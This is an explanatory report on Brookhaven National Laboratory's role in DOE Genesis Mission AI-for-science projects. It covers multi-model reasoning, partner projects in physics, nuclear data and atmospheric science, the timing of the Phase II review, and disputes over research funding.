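The weather and power models work equally well in the two cases. If the language model between them passes on only the best estimate of wind speed, the operator will think an overload is almost impossible. To avoid this, the system could draw 100 wind speeds from the weather model's range and run the power model on each. That takes 100 runs instead of one, and it works only if the weather model accurately estimates its own uncertainty.

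The calculation also assumes that the two models' errors are independent. If both were trained on the same faulty wind records, both could err in the same direction, and the true range would be wider than 16 megawatts.

Mistakes in handling the models also add up. If the language model chooses the wrong specialist or confuses the units in 5% of its calls, about 10% of answers that need two calls will contain such a mistake, as will nearly 19% of those that need four.

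### Beating a general model with tools

A strong general model that can call the weather and power models could already answer the operator's question. To show that "cross-domain reasoning" means something more, Park's team would have to outperform that setup on questions that require both models, using the same two models and a similar amount of computing.

The best argument for a closer connection is that tools discard information. FM4NPP's adapter turns thousands of points into a list of tracks, so a strange pattern that fits no track may never reach the language model. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) suggests that an AI model could take in physics data directly and detect subtle features that the usual summaries leave out, but presents this as one of its more speculative ideas.

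The evidence so far favors a general model as the core of the system. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested how well models reason about images from real experiments. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for the four trained specifically for science. The best of those four scored 29.0%. The models differed in size and training, so specialization may not be the cause of the gap. All of them work with language and images, and none did a job like FM4NPP's, which a general model can't easily take over.

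General models have a weakness that Park's project could address. *XDomainBench* (2026) tested them on 8,598 conversations across 20 scientific fields, in which later questions build on earlier answers. It found that performance fell unevenly as questions combined more fields, and that errors accumulated during a conversation until the reasoning collapsed.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most agents did 10% to 30% worse, on average, when they had to handle many kinds of task in one setting instead of one kind at a time. The agents used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best, so the drop may be smaller today.

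Adding a partner does not always help either. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), pairs of models had to agree on a path through a maze. A strong model paired with a weaker one did worse than two copies of the strong model, even though the strong model could reject bad moves. Order also mattered, with one pair scoring 0.77 when the stronger model went first and 0.62 when the weaker one did. In one exchange, the stronger model copied its partner's less careful style. A system like Park's may therefore work better if the general model plans the work and the specialists only supply results.

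RHIC's records could provide a realistic test because they should include past faults with known causes. When sPHENIX suddenly recorded fewer tracks, the cause might have been a fault in the detector or a problem with the beam, and telling them apart can require both detector and accelerator data. Park's team could give the same cases to its own system and to a general model that has FM4NPP as a tool, and count how many each diagnosed correctly.

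### ModCon and the supply of models

Most of the models that Park could connect will probably come through ModCon, the Genesis Mission's model-building consortium. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory directs it, and the Department of Energy announced $30 million for it. According to ModCon's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026), 16 early teams helped define what the program's platform should provide. These teams, including the MOAT accelerator team and the AXESS chip team, cover subjects such as fusion, combustion, critical minerals, biology and the power grid.

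ModCon is also developing much of what Brookhaven's description of the project calls for. Slides from its April town hall, ModCon (2026), present four relevant efforts:

- PRISM, a model meant to reason across several kinds of scientific data and answer questions in conversation
- APEIRON, software that detects when a model no longer matches new data and triggers further training
- a shared framework for running thousands of language models and agents at once
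- a "discovery engine" that lets a scientist describe a problem in ordinary language and assemble a workflow from existing models

The discovery engine relies on "cards", standard descriptions of what each model or agent does and where it fails. ModCon had assembled more than 330 by April, including some for models from outside the department. A language model could use these cards to choose a specialist. A card that stated the specialist's typical error would also help with the problem in the wind farm example.

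ModCon's *Transformational AI and Data* lists "composable multimodal reasoning" as one of the consortium's research aims, which is very close to the title of Park's project. With at most $750,000, Park's team can't duplicate this work and would do better to build on it. The two groups already have people in common. Ren and Yi Huang, who helped build FM4NPP, work with ModCon on data standards, and two other Brookhaven researchers are on its evaluation and workflow teams.

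The project could fill a gap by testing the combined system. APEIRON keeps an individual model up to date, but an update that improves one model can make joint answers worse, for example by breaking a translator. If each of the 16 teams updated its model once a month, some part of the system would change about every two days. Park's team could keep a fixed set of cross-domain questions with known answers, run it after every update, and restore the previous version of any model whose update lowered the score.

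## Brookhaven's part in thirty projects led elsewhere

Brookhaven also contributes to thirty Genesis Mission projects that other institutions lead. Universities lead 24, other Department of Energy laboratories lead five, and a company, Great Sky, leads one. Brookhaven counted 29 in July and added one to its list in October. The addition is probably a catalysis project at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California, the only one of the thirty missing from the Department of Energy's July list.

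Hamann's estimate of nearly $5 million covers only the seven projects that Brookhaven leads. Newsday gives no total for the thirty partner projects. At Phase I rates, they would cost $15 million to $22.5 million altogether, most of which will presumably go to the other institutions. If Brookhaven received a tenth of each budget, it would get another $1.5 million to $2.25 million.

### What the laboratory brings

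Brookhaven National Laboratory lists itself as a partner in all thirty projects, but gives only their titles, lead institutions and investigators. In the table, a link is "documented" if a published description names the Brookhaven facility, center or AI model involved. The other links are inferences from the projects' titles and the laboratory's known work.

| Facility or expertise | Documented link | Inferred link |
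|---|---|---|
| X-ray science at NSLS-II | Louisiana State: light sources | SLAC: catalysts; Penn State: turning alkanes into useful chemicals; Cornell: predicting the spectra of materials; Livermore: metal-binding proteins |
| Nanomaterials and chemistry | None | Columbia: materials assembled with DNA; University at Buffalo: chemical manufacturing |
| Nuclear and particle physics | Livermore and MIT: extending FM4NPP | Columbia: simulating the strong force; Oregon: simulating collisions; William & Mary: a model for several detectors; Stony Brook: particle tracking; Baruch College: particle jets in hot nuclear matter; New Mexico State: particle theory on quantum computers |
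| Nuclear data | St. Joseph's: evaluating measurements | None |
| Atmospheric science | None | Michigan Tech: droplet collisions; National Laboratory of the Rockies: the water cycle |
| Electronics and quantum devices | None | Stony Brook: self-healing electronics; Duke and Great Sky: brain-inspired hardware; MIT: quantum sensors; Florida State: quantum error correction |
| Computing and networks | None | Johns Hopkins: verified physics software; Texas State and George Mason: faster supercomputer programs; Nebraska: 6G wireless networks |
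| Power grid | None | Kentucky: extreme wind; Arkansas: attacks on AI models |
| Fusion | None | Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory: microwave heating |

The inference about Baruch's project is one of the safer ones, because the project concerns the quark-gluon plasma, the hot matter that RHIC's collisions produced. It is much less obvious what Brookhaven would add to a project on microwave heating for fusion.

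Brookhaven's descriptions of the seven projects it leads don't mention the Center for Functional Nanomaterials, the National Nuclear Data Center or, most surprisingly, NSLS-II. This may be partly because Brookhaven could lead only one application per focus area. Louisiana State University's (LSU's) light source project probably shares a focus area with Brown's digital twins, so joining LSU's application would have let Brookhaven take part in both.

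### Running and upgrading light sources

A synchrotron light source keeps electrons circling at nearly the speed of light, and they give off X-rays as magnets bend their path. Many research teams use the X-rays at once, so a fault in the machine can interrupt all their experiments.

Phillip Sprunger of LSU leads a project to make two of these machines, NSLS-II and LSU's 30-year-old Louisiana Light Source, more reliable. The third partner is RadiaSoft, a company that builds control-room software for the department's laboratories. According to Hahne's *LSU Wins Two Highly Competitive Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), the team wants AI to predict equipment failures weeks ahead, investigate faults and explain them to operators, keep the beam steady while magnets change strength, and improve how electrons enter the ring.

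Failures are hard to predict because they are rare. Suppose a light source has 1,000 power supplies, of which five will fail next month. A system that catches four of the five but falsely flags 2% of the healthy ones will issue about 24 warnings, and only one in six will be correct. The team may not see enough failures in nine months to test such a system, so it will probably need old maintenance records.

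Brookhaven also brings a design problem from its planned major upgrade of NSLS-II. Designers must choose a new lattice, the arrangement of magnets around the ring, which involves more than a hundred variables that affect one another. Even two options for each of 100 variables would give about 10³⁰ combinations.

The LSU team will train a physics-informed neural network, which learns from known physical laws as well as from examples, to track electrons through the magnets. Hahne reports that it should be thousands of times faster than conventional simulation. Like the surrogate models used in chip design, it could screen many designs quickly, and the slower simulation could then be used to check the best ones. Electrons circle the ring hundreds of thousands of times a second, so an error too small to notice in one lap could build up and change whether a simulated beam survives.

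Brookhaven was probably included in several other projects for its X-ray capabilities. Dimosthenis Sokaras, who leads SLAC's new catalysis project, also leads ISAAC, an earlier Genesis Mission effort, according to the Department of Energy's *ModCon Confab26* (2026). SLAC's *ISAAC* lists Brookhaven as a member and describes combining measurements from several national facilities with theory and published papers to learn how catalysts change as they work. The Department of Energy names Brookhaven as a collaborator on Livermore's project to design proteins that bind critical minerals. It doesn't describe Brookhaven's role, but X-rays can show how a protein holds a metal atom.

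Columbia's project on DNA-built materials would suit the Center for Functional Nanomaterials. Kim (2026) explains in *Columbia Engineering Faculty Members Awarded Genesis Mission Funding* that Kyle Bishop and his colleagues want scientists to be able to specify a three-dimensional structure and have software work out which DNA-linked parts will assemble into it. Robots would run the experiments, and the results would improve the next design.

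### Critical slowing down

Norman Christ of Columbia leads a project to speed up simulations of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. The theory of this force, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), is too hard to solve directly for a proton, so physicists divide space and time into a grid, or lattice, and have a computer generate random examples of the force field on it. They average over many examples to calculate quantities such as a particle's mass.

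The computer makes each example by altering the last one, usually with a method called hybrid Monte Carlo. Consecutive examples are therefore similar, and a thousand near-copies contain little more information than one. A finer grid gives more accurate results but makes this problem worse, an effect called critical slowing down. Each update mainly affects nearby points, and a feature the size of a proton covers more points on a finer grid, so changing it takes more updates.

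The table illustrates the computation needed if changes move randomly across the grid, so that covering twice as many points takes four times as many updates. Halving the spacing also creates 16 times as many points, because the grid has three dimensions of space and one of time.

| Grid spacing | Points in the grid | Updates per independent example | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
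| 1/2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 1/4 | 256 | 16 | 4,096 |

Better sampling can reduce only the number of updates. If it eliminated critical slowing down entirely, the computation required at the finest spacing would fall from 4,096 to 256.

Columbia University's one-sentence description of the project does not name a method. One candidate is to rewrite the problem in variables that are easier to sample, then convert the results back. In *Improvement in Autocorrelation Times Measured by the Master-Field Technique* (2025), Yamamoto, Boyle and colleagues, several of whom work at Brookhaven, tested a version that uses a fixed mathematical formula. *Neural Field Transformations for Hybrid Monte Carlo* (2025) replaces the formula with a neural network trained to smooth out the forces in the simulation. The conversion is reversible, and the calculation accounts for how the conversion stretches or compresses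 the field, so an imperfect network should slow the simulation without biasing the results.

Another approach is to make large-scale features of the field move faster, in effect by giving them less mass. Christ co-wrote *Riemannian manifold hybrid Monte Carlo in lattice QCD* (2021), which applies this idea. *Advances in algorithms for solvers and gauge generation* (2024) reports that Chulwoo Jung has since used it in four-dimensional simulations, where long-distance quantities became independent of their earlier values sooner for the same number of time-consuming force calculations. This method needs no AI, so it is a natural baseline for the new project.

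A third possibility is normalizing flows, neural networks that convert simple random numbers into realistic examples of the field. These examples need not resemble one another. MIT's *Lattice QCD at the Intelligence Frontier*, a set of slides for a separate Phase II proposal, calls normalizing flows the most promising remedy. The proposed team, which included Christ and two Brookhaven scientists, hoped to improve the precision of some calculations more than tenfold.

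A fair comparison should include the time spent running the network. If AI cut the number of updates per independent example from 100 to 20 but made each update take three times as long, the simulation would be only about 1.7 times as fast. The time spent training the network would reduce the gain further.

Brookhaven can probably contribute computers as well as people. Its *TIM Intro 2025* (2025) lists QCD computing among the facilities it supports. The laboratory may also have had little choice but to join as a partner, because Klimentov's project was probably the one application it could lead in focus area 14-C, which explicitly includes critical slowing down.

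### Simulating and interpreting collisions

The University of Oregon's project, MANGO, applies normalizing flows to the simulated collisions that physicists compare with LHC data. The software that generates these collisions typically proposes many candidates and keeps only some, so that each type of collision appears as often as theory predicts. If a flow raised the share of candidates kept from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the software would need a tenth as many. The University of Oregon's *UO physicist earns Genesis Mission award* (2026) gives the grant as $662,000 and lists Brookhaven and Brown University as collaborators. The team wants the method to work on ordinary processors and on graphics chips from different manufacturers. Stephanie Majewski, who leads the project, is a member of the ATLAS experiment, for which Brookhaven runs a large computing center.

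William & Mary's project is closer to FM4NPP, but its model will learn from several detector systems at once. Physicists often process each system's signals separately and combine them later, which can discard connections between them. Cristiano Fanelli's team will train specialized parts of one model on different aspects of the data. According to William & Mary (2026), the team will first use data from GlueX, an experiment at Jefferson Lab, and could later adapt the model for the Electron-Ion Collider. Brookhaven would have an obvious use for the result, but its role in the first nine months is less clear.

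### Evaluating nuclear data

St. Joseph's University, New York, leads a project with Brookhaven's National Nuclear Data Center to speed up work on the Evaluated Nuclear Structure Data File (ENSDF). This database holds recommended values for properties of atomic nuclei, such as energy levels and half-lives. Researchers use these values in nuclear energy, medicine and astrophysics.

The values need expert evaluation because published measurements often disagree. Suppose one experiment gives a half-life of 10.0 ± 0.1 hours and another 10.6 ± 0.2 hours. The usual weighted average, 10.12 ± 0.09 hours, has a smaller uncertainty than either measurement, even though the two differ by nearly three times their combined uncertainty. One of them may be wrong, so an evaluator has to read both papers and decide whether to average the results, reject one or increase the stated uncertainty.

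The database's age adds to the work. A 2021 conference abstract, *Modernization and Expansion of the Evaluated Nuclear Structure Data File Database (ENSDF)*, describes replacing the 80-column text format the database had used since it began. The database's developers were also working on machine learning to enter new results into XUNDL, a companion database of published results that experts have not yet evaluated. The new project addresses the evaluation itself.

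St. Joseph's University, New York (2026) describes the method as a "physics-informed, AI-enabled framework" with separate components for the main evaluation tasks. The university does not list those tasks, but they could include extracting numbers from papers, comparing measurements and checking them against physical laws. For example, a nucleus that drops from an energy level of 1,000 kiloelectronvolts to one of 400 should emit a gamma ray of almost exactly 600. If the software read 660 from a table, it could flag the mistake without using any other information about the experiment.

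Brookhaven's contribution is clearer here than in most partner projects. Researchers from the data center bring expertise in nuclear physics and data evaluation to the team, and St. Joseph's undergraduates will help build and test the components. Victoria Hong, the principal investigator, directs the university's master's program in cybersecurity. The team could test the system on evaluations that experts have finished but not yet published, and measure the hours saved and the errors introduced. A wrong but plausible value could do more harm than a slow evaluation, because other researchers would rely on it.

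### When droplets collide

Raymond Shaw's project at Michigan Tech is about the stage of rain formation when droplets collide and merge. Turbulence can increase rain formation and intensity up to sevenfold, but today's Earth system models leave out this effect, according to Kim.

According to Michigan Tech, the team will first record how the mix of droplet sizes in the university's Pi Chamber fluctuates over time and use those fluctuations to estimate basic physical quantities. It will then build a simplified model to predict when and how rain develops. The chamber's steady clouds suit this approach. When a chance burst of large droplets appears, the time it takes to fade gives information about how quickly droplets merge or fall out.

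Collisions will be hard to identify from size alone. Two droplets 20 micrometers across merge into one only about 25 micrometers across, a size that condensation can also produce. Collisions also cause little droplet growth in a chamber this short. The team therefore plans to use the measurements to check detailed simulations, which can then supply some of the AI's training data.

Michigan Tech lists Brookhaven as one of five partners but does not describe the laboratory's contribution. Brookhaven has studied drizzle for decades and has tested its high-resolution lidar in the Pi Chamber, so it could help with the theory and the measurements. It could also use its own chamber to produce clouds with different airflow patterns and test whether the simplified model works outside the chamber that supplied its data.

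## How the projects will be judged and what could follow

By the end of Phase I, each of Brookhaven's teams must have a working research procedure that uses AI and must have measured how much the AI helped. DOE will then decide whether the team may compete for a Phase II award.

### What counts as an AI advantage

The Department of Energy gives five examples of success in the RFA:

- better predictions or more scientific insight from well-prepared data
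- a closer link between data and experiments, to test hypotheses
- new AI models, with an analysis of how much they speed up discovery
- a measured relationship between performance and the amount of data or computing power
- better or faster experiments, for example through automation or settings chosen by AI

A team may also propose its own measure. DOE's description of Phase I includes no minimum gain. DOE asks for numbers that show whether an approach is "on a trajectory toward a transformative scientific capability", so a modest result that keeps improving could count for more than a better one that has leveled off. Suppose a model's error starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each time its training data double. The error would be about 10% after three doublings and about 5% after six. But six doublings would require 64 times as much data, which a small experiment may never produce.

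Letting teams choose their own measures makes sense for subjects as varied as chips and clouds, but it will make the projects hard to compare. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the think tank IFP, urges DOE to pursue fewer goals and define a measurable outcome for each. It cites the program's nuclear energy challenge, which aims to build reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half.

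### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

A speedup depends as much on how long the old method took as on how long the new one takes. For example, if an AI system tuned an instrument in two hours, the speedup would depend on how long tuning took before.

| Compared with | Time to tune | Speedup from AI |
|---|---|---|
| A new student working by hand | 40 hours | 20 times |
| An experienced operator | 12 hours | 6 times |
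| Ordinary optimization software | 3 hours | 1.5 times |

All three speedups are correct. If the laboratory now relies on the operator, the AI would let it tune the instrument six times faster. But it could get most of that gain from the ordinary software, so the 1.5-fold speedup is the relevant one for deciding whether to spend millions of dollars developing the AI.

Failures reduce the gain further. If the AI fails a quarter of the time and the operator has to start over, the average time rises from two hours to five, and the speedup over the operator falls from 6 times to 2.4 times.

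Tuning is also only part of an experiment. If an experiment takes 100 hours, including 12 that the operator spends tuning, an AI that never fails would cut the total to 90. The laboratory could then run about 11% more experiments, far short of the doubling of productivity that the Genesis Mission promises.

The 70% gain in beam intensity at Brookhaven's ion source has the same weakness, because it is measured against default settings. An experienced operator could also have improved on those settings, so the software's real advantage was the time it saved.

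### From the review to Phase II

DOE will hold a go/no-go review of every Phase I project no earlier than six months after the award starts. A team can ask to postpone its review by up to three months to finish planned work, such as an experiment. A full three-month delay would put the review at the scheduled end of the nine-month project.

| Start of the award | Earliest review | With the full extension |
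|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 (DOE's original plan) | 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| 22 July 2026 (the day of selection) | 22 January 2027 | 22 April 2027 |
| 1 October 2026 (an illustrative later start) | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

Passing the review makes a team eligible for Phase II but does not guarantee funding. The Department of Energy expects to choose "only a small fraction" of Phase I teams, and the other projects will end. A winning team could still face a gap in funding, because a project has only three months left after a six-month review, and the department took about 20 weeks after applications closed to announce most of this year's Phase II awards.

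Phase II teams may combine several Phase I teams, drop members, add researchers and take on more focus areas. Each must include a national laboratory and a company. Carini's and Sedlacek's projects already have a company partner, but a Brookhaven team whose only partner is a university would have to add a company.

Brookhaven's odds are hard to estimate because DOE has not said how small a fraction of the projects will advance. If one in ten advanced and all had the same chance, Brookhaven would have about a 52% chance of at least one of its seven projects advancing. At one in five, the chance would be 79%. The teams have already passed one highly selective round. Gil told Axios (2026), in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, that DOE had received more than 5,000 proposals, two and a half times as many as for its next largest call. DOE chose 278 in July, or about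 one in 18.

Advancing every project would cost too much. The July and October rounds produced about 283 Phase I projects, and continuing them all at $2 million to $5 million a year each would cost between $566 million and $1.4 billion a year.

### A deadline that falls before the review

DOE set 17 December 2026 as the deadline for this year's Phase I winners to apply for Phase II. That date never fitted the rest of the timetable, because even a project that started on 1 July would not reach six months until January. A team that began work on the day of the July announcement would have had less than five months to get results.

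DOE does not appear to have changed the 17 December deadline. It amended the RFA three times in April, moving the deadline for Phase I applications from 28 April to 1 May, but kept the December date, according to the Department of Energy's *Informational Webinar* (2026). (It also began asking for one application from each team's lead institution, after first encouraging partners to apply separately.) DOE's official listing, which includes a document updated on 20 July, also gives 17 December as the closing date. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026), a notice for another program, was updated on 7 October and links to the April version of the RFA, so DOE had probably not amended the RFA again by then.

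The original RFA may explain the mismatch, because it allows the leader of a Phase I project to apply for Phase II during the go/no-go process. Teams might therefore apply in December and have DOE consider the application and the review together. But in its April slides, DOE says the review determines whether a team is eligible to apply, which implies that the review comes first.

A team that misses the deadline may still be able to apply because the RFA stays open, but DOE may decline late applications without reading them. DOE also plans to amend the RFA or issue a new one in fiscal year 2027, which began in October, for a second competition in both phases.

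If the December deadline stands, the teams' earlier research could matter more than their Phase I work. For this year's Phase II applications, DOE required preliminary results showing that AI had sped up or improved the work. Applicants who needed an experimental facility also had to show that its manager would give them access, and DOE did not guarantee computing time. Brown's team, for example, might need a promise of beam time before applying to expand its digital twin project.

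### What a Phase II project looks like

Brookhaven already leads one Phase II project, the foundation model of the electric grid that DOE announced in September. Hamann's team applied directly for Phase II, which DOE allowed for teams that believed they had already met the Phase I goals. The project therefore gives a good idea of how large a Phase II award is but little idea of how a Phase I team wins one.

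| Award | Total | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I project | $0.5 million to $0.75 million | 9 months | $0.67 million to $1 million (annual rate) |
| Brookhaven's grid model | $14.2 million | 3 years | $4.7 million |
| Average Phase II award in October | $13.3 million | 3 years | $4.4 million |
| Prometheus, Idaho National Laboratory | $60 million | 3 years | $20 million |

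The grid project's yearly funding is about five to seven times that of a Phase I project. Prometheus, the largest award according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026), receives more than four times as much as the grid project. DOE's April amendments allow Phase II budgets outside the usual range where appropriate.

The grid model is meant to show quickly what would happen if utilities connected large new electricity users. Power flows along many routes at once, so a new factory or data center can change the flow on distant lines. Planners also have to check that the grid would survive the loss of a line or generator. Testing 1,000 combinations of new users in each of the 8,760 hours of a year, with each of 100 possible equipment failures, would take 876 million calculations.

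Hamann's team wants to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second. That speed is useful only if the model is also accurate. If it misjudged one scenario in a thousand, planners would have a million wrong answers. They could use slower conventional software to recheck the cases closest to an overload, but that would miss any dangerous case the model had wrongly placed well within the limits. A fair test of the speedup would also have to give the conventional software comparable computing power, since it can run many scenarios at once.

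The team is much larger than a Phase I team. Brookhaven's announcement lists 26 collaborators, including another national laboratory, five universities, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM Research and several utilities. The utilities contribute operating data and experience, while researchers and technology companies contribute AI expertise and computing. An equal split of the $10.3 million that does not go to Brookhaven would give each collaborator about $130,000 a year, so some probably take part mainly to get access to the model or influence its design. More than 150 organizations contribute to the wider GridFM effort, whose software is open source.

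### The October round

The 12 Phase II projects that DOE added on 8 October include a digital twin of a fusion machine and work on enzyme design, geothermal energy and the extraction of rare-earth elements. The 12 also include MOAT-Core and AXESS, the accelerator and chip projects that overlap with Brown's and Mandal's.

So is MIT's project on simulating the strong force, whose proposed team included two Brookhaven scientists. The laboratory may therefore gain more from the round than its listed Phase I projects alone would bring.

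The round could make it harder for some of Brookhaven's own teams to win Phase II funding. If Brown or Mandal applies, DOE may question paying for a second large project on a similar subject. Their case would be stronger if they offered something the existing projects lack, such as a calibrated model of a working accelerator.

### Does Genesis take money from other research?

The Genesis Mission competes with other research for much of its money. According to IFP, most of the funding for the $320 million in early awards and this year's $294 million call comes from DOE's regular annual budget or the laboratories' internal research funds. The 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian work on AI for science. Even if DOE spent all of that on the early awards and this year's call, it would cover only about a quarter of their combined $614 million.

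The most specific claim of harm concerns nuclear physics. In *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*, Almeida (2026) reported that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their program budgets would fall by about a third, although Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding roughly steady. Almeida also reported that nuclear physics grants had fallen 18%, to about $196 million, and that DOE was expected to move a further 10% to Genesis.

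Almeida writes for Granted AI, a company that helps researchers find grants, and the account appears to be secondhand, so these figures need confirmation. They also don't clearly show that Genesis caused the whole loss. If the 18% fall had other causes, the transfer to Genesis would be the smaller part of the loss. A second Granted AI article, *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, puts the whole nuclear physics budget at $866 million. Grants are less than a quarter of that, so they could shrink sharply while the total barely changed.

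In an interview published on 20 November, Gil "pushed back on reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis" (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In April he had defended the White House's proposed cuts to federal science programs, arguing that AI was making research more efficient and private money was filling more of the gap (Semafor, 2026, *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China*). He also said then that the Genesis budget would grow.

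The dispute may partly be about what counts as diversion. If DOE spends nuclear physics money on a nuclear physics project that uses AI, the field as a whole loses nothing, but a physicist whose work wouldn't benefit from AI may still lose a grant. DOE could settle the matter by publishing how much each research program contributed to Genesis and how many ordinary grants that program renewed before and after.

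Concerns about funding for other science predate the awards. In late 2025 the journalist Cho reported fears that new DOE offices for AI and fusion would shrink the Office of Science. The White House's fiscal 2027 budget request proposed more research money for only one of the office's science divisions, fusion, according to the American Institute of Physics. On the day DOE announced the July awards, the White House's senior science adviser said that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

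### The effect on Brookhaven

Brookhaven is vulnerable to any cut in physics funding because nuclear physics money paid for RHIC and supports the EIC, and many of its scientists work in high energy physics. The year's $293.76 million Genesis call equals about two-thirds of the $430.6 million that the Department of Energy (2026) reported for high energy physics research in fiscal 2026.

The published figures are national, so they don't show whether Brookhaven has lost money to Genesis. If Almeida's figures are right, moving 10% of nuclear physics grants would cut about $20 million nationwide. Brookhaven would lose money overall if its scientists bore more than about a quarter of that cut, even if it kept all of the nearly $5 million from its seven awards. The two kinds of funding also serve different purposes. A nine-month award can pay for a test of an idea, but a graduate student needs support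 for years.

To continue, the seven projects will need funding from Congress as well as good results. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at DOE. A Senate draft would instead allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. That is less than the lowest estimate for continuing every Phase I project, and it would also have to cover other parts of the program. Gil told Wilkinson that Genesis was already "limited by funding".

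As of late November, DOE was operating on temporary funding at 2026 levels that was due to expire on 11 December. The deadline for follow-on applications is six days later, so teams may have to apply before they know how much money Phase II will have.
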